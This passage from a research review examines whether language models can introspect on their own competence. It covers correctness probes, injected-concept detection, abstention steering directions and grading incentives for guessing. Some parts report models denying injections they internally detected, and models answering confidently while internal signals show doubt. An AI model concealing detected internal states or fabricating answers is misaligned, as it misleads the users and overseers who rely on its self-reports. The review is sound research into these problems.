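One experiment found a signal that the difficulty of the question can't explain. After its first test, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* ran another on 1,164 new logic questions. A baseline that combined the model's confidence in its tokens with facts about the question, such as its length and number of proof steps, had an AUROC of 0.681. A probe of the hidden states after 48 tokens scored 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the gain of 0.053 over the baseline could still be chance (plausible range −0.006 to 0.109). However, when the probe compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, against 52% for the baseline.

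The probe may have detected how soon an answer reached its conclusion, since the wrong answer got there before the right one in most pairs. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe succeeded in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer concluded sooner and in only 52% of the rest. A classifier that used only the words in the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe. The result is also limited to one model and one type of question. The same comparison gave 53% on GSM8K and 57% on a sister model, neither clearly different from chance.

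These findings weaken the claim that early hidden states reveal how a particular attempt will go. They are much weaker evidence about competence, which is how often a model succeeds at a question. That rate is the same for every attempt, so even a model that estimated its own success rate perfectly would score 0.5 within each question. A signal of difficulty could therefore also be one of competence, provided it measures how hard the question is for this model and not for models or people in general.

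Lugoloobi and colleagues compared difficulty for models with difficulty for people. They used about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition, with difficulty ratings calculated from students' results. Probes could recover both the human rating (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) and the model's success rate (0.40 to 0.64) from the same hidden states. The probe for the model's success predicted GPT-OSS-20B's results better than the human rating did at every reasoning setting. As the model reasoned for longer, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the human ratings fell from about 0.65 to 0.45.

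The hidden states therefore contain information beyond whether people find a problem hard. But the same problems may well be hard for different language models, and if so, another model's hidden states would be just as informative.

### Predicting one model's success from another

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict which exam questions each model would answer correctly. Without seeing the answers, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. When shown the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen knows more of the subject matter.

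The tie is weaker evidence than it looks because Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly. A predictor that always predicted a correct answer would do about as well as the two that tied, so two predictors with almost no information could also tie.

Their other experiments make a better case that outsiders can predict a model's mistakes. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the records of eight models predicted which of Gemma 3 27B's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.811 when it was trained only on Gemma's record. Apparently, much of what predicts Gemma's mistakes also predicts other models' mistakes. Outsiders can also know a model's general ability, which can be very informative. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) reports that when several models attempt the same programming issue, knowing only which model produced each run separates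 failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.72. Predictors that follow the run itself score 0.60 to 0.61.

A fairer test of privileged access uses questions that some models answer correctly and others don't. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the success of each of three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from its own hidden states and from those of the other two. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no reliable advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe on Gemma's hidden states could predict Llama's success fairly well by detecting whether Gemma would succeed.

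The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On factual questions, probes of the model's own hidden states now did better than the best outside probe for every model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect one. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from retrieving facts. In mathematics there was no advantage at any depth, and on one set of word problems the other models' hidden states did better.

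This is probably the best evidence of privileged access to competence, but the effect is small. In a version of the test that included a larger Qwen model, the published differences on TriviaQA imply that a model's own hidden states scored between about 0.49 and 0.57 on these questions, averaged over layers. Some of the advantage may also arise because the other model's hidden states are misleading. If they reveal whether that model itself will succeed, they give the wrong prediction whenever the two models differ. But this would still be information specific to one model.

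Whether a model has stored a singer's birthplace depends on its particular training, and the question contains few clues about this. The difficulty of a mathematics problem, however, is mostly clear from the problem itself, so similar models can judge it about equally well.

### Correctness or the model's own judgement

A probe trained to detect correct answers may instead detect answers that the model would rate as correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates correctness from the model's own rating by looking for cases where they conflict. In Lu's example, a model wrongly answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and then, when asked whether the answer is correct, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86.

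Lu sampled eight answers to each question, kept questions with both right and wrong answers, and picked one of each. The model then judged them, and Lu kept only the confident judgements. This gives four groups: right answers that the model endorses (A) or rejects (B), and wrong answers that it endorses (C) or rejects (D). Let μ be a group's average hidden state at the end of the answer, before the request for a judgement. Then

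W_judgement = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

W_correct = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

W_judgement points from rejected to endorsed answers, and W_correct points from wrong to right ones. Their sum is μ_A − μ_D, the direction found by contrasting answers on which correctness and judgement agree. Comparing group B (right but rejected) with group C (wrong but endorsed) shows which component matters more. A direction for correctness should score B higher than C, and a direction for the model's judgement should do the reverse.

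Lu computed the directions on mathematics questions and tested them on questions about film actors, then did the reverse, with four models of up to 14 billion parameters. In all eight tests, W_judgement ranked endorsed answers above rejected ones, while W_correct ranked right answers above wrong ones less often than chance. Even a direction computed from the difference between right and wrong answers, without using the model's judgements, favoured the wrong answers that the model endorsed. Each question supplied one right and one wrong answer, so question difficulty can't explain that result.

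These cases were deliberately unusual, so they don't show how often a probe would be misled in ordinary use. They suggest that the part of the signal that carries over between subjects is the model's opinion of its answer, much as Kumaran's probes followed a model's commitment to an answer. In one sense, that makes the signal more about the model and less about the facts, but endorsing 197 is still a judgement about arithmetic. It would meet the second-order condition only if the model also represented that judgement as its own and possibly mistaken.

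### Predicting and describing one's own behaviour

In a separate group of experiments, researchers ask models about themselves. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers to a prompt, and the models did this better than other models trained on the same behaviour. Ashuach and colleagues point out that this advantage often holds only in simple settings. Singh and colleagues add that a model could succeed by working out the answer it would give and then identifying the property from that answer. An outsider can't easily work out the model's answer, so the result does suggest privileged access, but the model doesn't have to represent any of its own states.

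Models perform worse in some tests of knowledge they already have. Lu cites Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in which models' answers to direct questions could fail to match their knowledge of language.

Singh and colleagues regard an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) as the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 people who choose between things such as condos or refrigerators, and randomly set how much weight each person gives to five attributes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on examples of the choices but never showed them the weights. When the models were asked how much weight they gave each attribute, their answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. Further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for choices not covered in that training.

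Common sense can't explain these results, because the original models' guesses were unrelated to the weights. But the training may have stored facts about the preferences, and the model may be recalling those facts rather than observing a decision as it happens. A stored fact about competence would still be useful. A tendency to fail at a certain kind of question is a stable trait, like a preference, and a model might learn to describe it in the same way.

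In other experiments, researchers directly ask models to report on their hidden states. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups by a property of the model's hidden states, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues reproduced this with Llama 3.1 8B and trained simple classifiers on the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer processes them. On labels taken from the main direction of variation in the hidden states, the classifiers did at least as well as the model. When the researchers used a direction unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

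Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which a model reports how strongly it holds a stored fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt names Rome instead. The models chose the right label out of three 42 to 54% of the time. Classifiers that received only the embeddings of two names, without the prompt, were right 48 to 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the labels partly reflect how common the names are, which would again make familiarity the simpler explanation.

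### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey avoided this difficulty by changing the hidden states directly, so the text contains no clue to the change. To get a direction for "all caps", for example, Lindsey recorded Claude's hidden states on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its hidden states on a control prompt. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. Lindsey added the direction to the residual stream on some trials but not others.

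Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. When the concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues say that Claude reported very few injections on trials without one.

The model was asked whether it noticed anything unexpected, which is a harder test than asking what it was thinking about. An injected impulse to say "bread" could directly produce the word "bread", but not a "yes". Lindsey takes this as indirect evidence that the model registers something about its own state.

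In another test, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When asked, Claude called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's hidden states before that word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its answer about what it had meant to say therefore depended partly on its earlier hidden states.

### How models detect an injection

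*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies how open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, detect injected thoughts. The base model reported an injected thought on about 42% of trials, whether or not there was one. The chat version detected fewer injections but had no false alarms under several wordings of the prompt. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training, training on good responses alone did not produce the ability. It appeared with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response.

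The mechanism resembles the one Lindsey and colleagues found for questions about unknown names. "Gate" features in later layers promote the answer "No" by default. An injected concept activates features in earlier layers that suppress the gates, and the model can then answer "Yes". Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate features in later layers. The naming is less surprising, since adding a direction for "bread" makes the model more likely to produce that word.

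Chat training also seems to make models deny what they detect. When the researchers removed the direction for refusals from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) studied a model that denied detecting an injection even though its internal states showed that it had. Changing the prompt raised reported detection from 0.3% to 39.9%.

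### A control that changes only the prompt

In Lindsey's experiment, the trials with an injection are the only unusual ones, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would do just as well as one that could detect changes to its hidden states. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and relates everything to that concept. This makes the model's state unusual without any injection.

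Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original two kinds of trial. But when the only options were an injected thought or nothing, both models often called the obsessive prompts injections. Adding "a change to the prompt" as a third option did not help. Llama's accuracy was close to chance, and it was strongly biased toward reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly reported nothing. Gemma 3 27B also failed this version.

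The researchers could not run this control on Lindsey's Claude models, and they think training could probably teach a model to separate the two kinds of interference. Passing the test would not prove that a model represents its own states, since it might recognise some typical mark of an injection. A model could also fail the test while monitoring its states, if it couldn't tell where a change came from. The control shows only that the original results can be explained without self-monitoring.

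The early features of the mechanism found in Gemma respond to changes in many directions, so a simple bias towards "Yes" can't explain detection, but a general detector of odd states could work in the same way. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) similarly argue, based on models' mistakes, that models detect an anomaly without reliably identifying its content, and often guess a common word.

### From injected concepts to missing facts

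A model might detect every injected concept and still be unable to tell which questions it can answer. An injection puts something into the hidden states that the prompt would not normally produce. When a model can't recall a birth year, its hidden states may be ordinary, since unfamiliar names appear throughout its training. A detector of unusual states could also easily miss a confident error, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago.

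The injection experiments still show that a model's statements about itself can depend on its internal states, so it is reasonable to ask whether its statements about what it knows do too. Researchers could use Lindsey's method to test this by changing the competence signal, keeping the question the same, and checking whether the model's estimate of its own success changes. If chat training can stop a model from reporting an injection it has detected, then a model's failure to report doubt is weak evidence that it has no internal signal of doubt.

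Singh and colleagues also describe what would make a stronger case for self-monitoring, and their proposals apply to competence. An internal state that means "I don't know this" should respond to many kinds of missing knowledge, and the rest of the network should use it, for example to hedge or decline. The state should also be separable from the cues that usually accompany it. Separating it from familiarity would require questions about famous subjects where the model lacks the answer, as with Karpathy's papers, and questions about obscure subjects where it knows the answer.

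## Whether models act on the signal when they answer or decline

A model could have a reliable internal signal that it doesn't know the answer to a question and still answer it. Che and Li found something close to this in Gemma 2 2B, where the latents for familiar and unfamiliar names, at their natural strength, had little effect on whether the model abstained. But those latents respond to names, and a more general confidence signal might have more influence. This seems to depend heavily on the model and on how the prompt presents the choice to answer or decline.

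### An explicit option to decline

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B) on 1,000 factual questions, each rewritten with four possible answers. In the first of four phases, the models had to choose one of the answers. The researchers took a model's confidence to be the probability it gave to its choice, after a correction:

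pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the raw score (logit) that the network gives to option i, and τ is a number chosen to calibrate the probabilities on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4o, τ was 4.1, so its uncorrected probabilities were far too extreme. If there were only two options and their scores differed by 4, the correction would lower the leading option's probability from 98% to 73%. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90.

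In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option for declining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question did have one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time. It was less likely to decline questions on which it had been more confident in the first phase, when it could not decline. Each 10-percentage-point increase in that confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of 77%. The researchers also tried to predict whether GPT-4o would decline from the question's difficulty, its wording and how easily they could retrieve relevant text. Confidence had an effect about ten times as large as any of these.

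However, being able to decline questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only 5.4 points, from 63.7% when it had to answer everything to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. If the option to decline didn't otherwise change its answers, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right. With an AUROC of 0.90, declining the 57% of questions it was least confident about should have raised accuracy much more. Confidence therefore influences which questions GPT-4o declines, but much of the choice depends on something else.

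### Changing the confidence and the threshold

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention by steering Gemma's hidden states. They selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and subtracted the average hidden state for the low-confidence questions from the average for the high-confidence ones. Because all 50 answers were correct, the resulting direction could not simply represent correctness. They then added or subtracted this direction on 500 other questions.

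Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions. It declined 66.5% at the strongest setting toward low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest setting toward high confidence. It answered nearly three times as many questions at the high-confidence setting as at the low-confidence setting, but its accuracy on the questions it answered was only slightly lower, at 53.7% compared with 59.2%. The steering additions were at most about 6% of the hidden state's usual length, far smaller than the additions Che and Li audited, though even a small addition can move the hidden state outside its natural range along a direction.

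It is less clear that the direction represents confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two groups by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the direction could partly represent an inclination to decline. The same problem affects their estimate that 67% of steering's effect came from shifting probability from the fifth option to the real answers, and 26% from a change in how Gemma acted on a given level of confidence. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it declined exactly when the fifth option was most probable. Attributing most of the change in abstention to a shift in those probabilities therefore comes close to restating that change.

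In the fourth phase, the researchers changed the rule instead. They told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a threshold T, which ranged from 0 to 100%. A perfectly obedient model with 80% confidence would switch from answering to declining when T passed 80%. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to do either was roughly

T₅₀ = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, this gives about 46%, so GPT-4o was far more cautious than its instructions required. But the threshold and GPT-4o's earlier confidence had similarly large effects, as expected if the model compares the two.

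The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often Gemma declined. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma declined less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of questions in the second phase. The finding that confidence predicts declining in every model analyzed therefore applies only to models that decline fairly often when given the option.

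The signal these models act on also differs from correctness, so a model that declines when it is unsure will still give wrong answers when it is confident. Gemma's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.62 for predicting whether its answer was right, and a probe on the hidden state just before the answer scored 0.59. Any further information about correctness in that state did not help predict when Gemma would decline (0.51). This agrees with Kumaran's separate finding that Gemma's choice to show or withdraw an answer follows its commitment more closely than correctness.

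### Detecting an invented name and answering anyway

Galeone and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matched questions about real ones. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 of 26 onward. Yet Gemma made up an answer about 70% of the time on a set of 100 questions about invented things.

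The perfect score is less impressive because "Norlandia" looks invented. The length of the name's embedding vector, before any layer had processed it, was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly. One attention head also separated obscure real names from common ones (AUROC 0.993), so the signal doesn't only reflect whether something exists, although obscure names also appear less often in text.

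The researchers then tested whether directions that detect invented names could make Gemma decline. The first was the difference between Gemma's average hidden states for invented and real names. Adding it made Gemma decline less often. They built the second from Gemma's output weights, where each token has a direction that raises its probability. They averaged the directions for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The". This direction also detected invented names almost perfectly. Adding it reduced fabrication from about 70% to about 40%, and Gemma still answered all 50 questions about real things.

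For comparison, they built a refusal direction in the same way from tokens such as "cannot" and "doesn't". It was nearly at right angles to both detection directions (cosine similarity −0.06 with the first and 0.12 with the second), which were also nearly at right angles to each other (0.11). Gemma evidently has no single direction that stores the fact that a name is invented. Many directions can reveal it, and the one a probe finds may have little influence on the output.

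Galeone and colleagues tried to combine detection and refusal by rotating the second detection direction toward the refusal direction:

d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_refuse

Here d_refuse is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to d_detect. At θ = 15°, the result is 0.97 parts detection to 0.26 parts refusal. The table shows its effect on new questions.

| Questions | Without steering | With the rotated direction |
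|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names (30) | 40% declined | 73% declined |
| Plausible invented facts (30) | 13% declined | 60% declined |
| Easy real facts (25) | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Obscure real facts (20) | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real names that sound invented (10) | 60% correct | 60% correct |

The rotation may not be the cause of this large increase. In an earlier trial with 20 easier invented names, Gemma declined 60% without steering, 85% with the unrotated detection direction and 90% with the rotated one. The last two figures differ by one question. The larger test compared the rotated direction only against no steering, so the unrotated direction might have worked nearly as well there.

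The angle between the detection and refusal directions also doesn't predict what a model will do. In Llama 3.2 1B, the two directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.20), but the model declined every question about an invented name, so detection must lead to refusal by some other route. Gemma's angle barely changed during chat training, so chat training did not work by bringing the two directions together.

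A model can detect that a name is unfamiliar and still almost never decline to answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on equal numbers of well-known, obscure and invented athletes. The models' hidden states separated familiar from unfamiliar names almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. Yet the 2,520 sampled answers included only two refusals and one hedged reply. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering can suppress abstention as easily as induce it.

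### Declining for different reasons

A direction computed from invented and real names does control abstention in some models. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, studied three reasons to decline, mainly in Qwen3-4B. They used pairs of prompts that differed in as few words as possible:

- **Ambiguity:** "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" was paired with the same question about "the 2006 film".
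- **Missing knowledge:** "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?", about an invented book, was paired with the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*.
- **Human values:** a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock was paired with one for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan.

The researchers computed a direction for each of the three reasons for declining by subtracting the average hidden state on prompts the model should answer from the average on prompts it should decline. Adding any of these directions in the middle layers made the model decline more often, including on questions it should have answered, and subtracting them made it decline less often. Random directions had no clear effect. Directions computed from unmatched prompts had smaller effects, presumably because they also captured differences in topic and style.

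The missing-knowledge direction resembles the one that made Gemma decline less often in Galeone's experiment. The models, prompts and steering strengths all differ, so it is hard to say why the results are opposite. At the least, the gap between detection and control does not occur in all language models.

The three directions overlapped slightly, with cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.19, compared with about 0.02 for unrelated directions. Steering with one could therefore affect another kind of abstention. For example, Qwen declined to say who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*, but named a nonexistent actress after the researchers subtracted the values direction. Subtracting the ambiguity direction also reduced abstention on missing knowledge, but it barely affected refusals of harmful requests.

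Models use overlapping but partly different mechanisms to decline when they don't know the answer and to refuse a harmful request. A developer who tries to make a model more willing to discuss sensitive subjects could therefore also make it fabricate more. The evidence comes from two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the researchers tested the directions on the same kind of prompts they had used to compute them.

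### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Galeone and Itai started from a difference between questions and tested whether it affected whether a model answered or declined. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* works backward from that choice, trying to explain why models answer questions they should decline. It covers ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters each.

The researchers sorted each model's possible first tokens into those that usually begin an abstention, such as the start of "Insufficient evidence", and all the rest. They then compared the highest logit in each group:

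Δ = z_commit − z_abstain

A positive margin Δ means the model leans toward answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

Because the residual stream is a running sum, the researchers could split the margin into a contribution from each attention head and MLP. If cₖ is the output of component k, and u_commit and u_abstain are the output weights for the two tokens, then

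Δ = κ + Σ vₖ, where vₖ = (u_commit − u_abstain) · cₖ

The term κ covers contributions that don't come from a head or an MLP. A positive vₖ pushes toward answering and a negative one toward declining. Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on one unanswerable question. If the earlier components had contributed +8.25, for example, the later ones would have contributed −5, a strong push toward declining but not enough to make the model decline.

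To find the components that matter most, the researchers multiplied the output of each by a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on), and trained only the gates:

1. They first trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those values, they trained again with added pressure to open every gate. If a gate stayed closed, they called its component abstention-promoting.
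3. They went back to the values from step 1 and trained with pressure to close every gate. If a gate stayed open, they called its component commitment-promoting.

Most gates followed the pressure. The rest made up the circuit, which contained 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, some answerable and some not. The unanswerable ones were open questions with no definitive answer, questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and questions that require several documents, one of which was missing. Across the thirty combinations of model and benchmark, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811 (range 0.640 to 0.913). Still, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

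The running total of contributions suggests how this happens. On unanswerable questions, it rose toward answering until about 80% of the way through the network, whether the model went on to answer wrongly or correctly decline. It then fell sharply for the questions the model declined. For those it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% and then fell too late to prevent an answer. The researchers conclude that models build up a commitment to answer in earlier layers and that later components correct it too weakly.

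Lindsey and colleagues found almost the reverse in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seemed to decline by default unless it recognised a name. Different chat training may have given the models different defaults.

### What the circuit's labels mean

The experiments that switched components off complicate this account. As expected, removing the abstention-promoting components flipped more decisions from declining to answering (17.1%) than the other way (7.8%). But removing the *commitment-promoting* components had a stronger effect in the same direction, flipping 31.7% to answering and 3.4% to declining. It also lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.03 for the abstention-promoting components.

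The gating method may explain this. Training opens the gate of any component that contributes more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. For example, a component that contributes nothing on answerable questions and −3 on unanswerable ones creates doubt on unanswerable questions, but its gate would stay open, so it would count as commitment-promoting. Some components with that label therefore probably help the model recognise when to decline.

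The results of increasing the components' output fit the labels better. When the researchers amplified the commitment-promoting components up to threefold, the models answered 41.8% of unanswerable questions, up from 29.6%. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components lowered that rate from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the models also declined 41.5% of answerable questions, up from 32.0%. Extreme amplification of the commitment-promoting components almost eliminated unnecessary abstention, but the models still answered some unanswerable questions under extreme amplification of the abstention-promoting ones.

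Before any intervention, the models wrongly declined answerable questions about as often as they wrongly answered unanswerable ones. A correction that is too weak can explain only the wrongly answered questions. The margin seems to be a poor summary of the information in the components, which would also explain why a small classifier trained on their separate contributions leads to better decisions than the margin.

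The benchmark labels also limit the conclusion, because they mark questions that nobody could answer from the information given, not facts that a particular model lacks. When a document is missing, a model might know the answer from training, but its reply would still count as a failure to abstain. The study shows that models often fail to act on signs that a question is unanswerable, but it did not test whether they also ignore signs that they themselves don't know an answer.

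### Why the results differ

The evidence for and against models acting on the signal comes from different situations. Kumaran and colleagues gave models a numbered option for declining and encouraged them to use it. In ordinary conversation, a model has to decline unprompted and in its own words. The studies also measured different things. The probability of a chosen answer comes from the same computation that produces the answer, so it is already close to the output. A representation of whether Norlandia exists forms much earlier, and the model might use it for something else, such as controlling how much it recalls.

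The results suggest that uncertainty about an answer affects abstention, but weakly or not at all unless training or the prompt provides a suitable rule. The clearest example is Gemma 3 27B, which almost never declined under one prompt wording and often declined under another, although its knowledge was the same in both cases. The link from confidence to abstention is better supported than the link from detecting an unfamiliar name, which varies between models.

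### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that common ways of grading models teach them to guess rather than decline when they are unsure. Suppose a model assigns probability p to its answer being right. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, answering earns p points on average and declining earns none, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making. The researchers prove that declining is never the best choice under any grading scheme of this kind, even if the model is uncertain which answers the grader will accept.

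If a wrong answer costs L points and declining still earns 0, answering is worth p − L(1 − p) on average. That is positive only when

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. If there is no penalty, it should always guess.

Most widely used benchmarks do not penalize a wrong answer more than declining to answer, so guessing can raise a model's score. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on a set of factual questions because it answered nearly all of them, although it got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined many more and made far fewer mistakes. The first version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included results from several of the benchmarks the paper reviewed. Developers use such scores to choose training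 data, methods and models, so they can end up with a model that guesses even if no single training step rewards guessing.

This would explain how a model can detect doubt and answer anyway. Training that rewards guesses teaches the model not to decline because of doubt, but it creates no incentive to remove the doubt itself, which may be useful for other things. However, this argument is about incentives, and the researchers did not look for the effect inside a model. A model might also fail to act on doubt because its training never connected doubt with declining.

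Their experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 offers some indirect support. With a penalty of 1 point for wrong answers, GPT-5 scored 0.05 per question when the prompt did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it explained the scoring. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, Claude by 0.07 and Gemini by 0.03. So all four had some information about which answers to withhold, but did not use it by default. They remained overconfident even when told the scoring. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question.

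OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* correctly concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain. But a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones would have to abstain on both to avoid hallucinating.

### How often frontier models decline

Frontier models have become considerably better at deciding when to answer or decline since late 2025. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, released a set of difficult factual questions and scored models by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining. Even the best models scored just above zero. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 on the revised version from October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most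 models' scores, so easier questions can't explain the rise.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 70% of those it did not get right.

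This large gap could reflect Claude's greater willingness to guess as much as a weaker sense of what it knows. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, so Claude gave about 9 more right answers and 17 or 18 more wrong ones per hundred questions. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost half a point, the two models would score about the same.

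In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) used questions closer to the limits of a particular model. Their 3,000 questions cover invented things, events after the model's training data ended, very obscure facts, and documents with the answer removed. In August 2026, they tested 14 models without search or extended reasoning and counted how often each one declined or hedged. The table shows some of the results.

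| Model | Declined or hedged | Unhedged right answers | Unhedged wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 10% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 13% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 9% | 63% |

GPT-5.4-mini gave an unhedged wrong answer to nearly two-thirds of the questions. The program that classified the responses found larger differences between models than human coders did, so the true gaps are probably smaller. Newer models were not always more cautious. Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, held back as often as Claude 4.5 Haiku and more often than Claude 5 Sonnet, though Sonnet answered more questions correctly.

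A model that declined every question would have a 100% rate of declining, so a high rate does not show that a model acts on a competence signal. Şenol and colleagues partly checked for indiscriminate declining by restoring the missing information to the documents. The models then answered almost all of those questions correctly, so they were not declining indiscriminately. But that check covers information in the prompt, and there is no equally simple way to restore a fact missing from a model's weights. On the obscure facts, the 14 models gave correct, unhedged answers 24% of the time, so declining was not always the right choice even there.

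## Whether a model's stated confidence comes from the signal

A model that answers a question can still warn the user by stating how sure it is. But phrases like "80% sure" are common in training text, so a model could write a plausible number without using any internal estimate. Researchers have traced the number back through the network, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, to find out where it comes from.

### Computed when asked, or stored beforehand

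*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a March 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, compares two hypotheses. The first is that the model computes its confidence from the question and answer only when prompted to state it. The second is that the model evaluates its answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result, and retrieves it if prompted.

Gemma answered trivia questions and got 77% right. It then saw each question again with its own answer, followed by instructions to rate that answer, without reasoning, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

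The two positions that matter in this second prompt are the line break just after the answer and the colon at the end, where Gemma writes its rating. Attention covers only earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the line break can depend on the question and answer but not on the later request for a rating. If the first hypothesis is right, nothing at the line break should be specifically about confidence. The token after the line break served as a control.

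The researchers first steered Gemma with a direction computed from 50 correct answers, 25 that it had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". Adding this direction at the line break changed the rating most in layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the control token. It also had no effect at the token just before the answer, where the network chooses the answer's first word, so the rating doesn't seem to come directly from the state that produced the answer.

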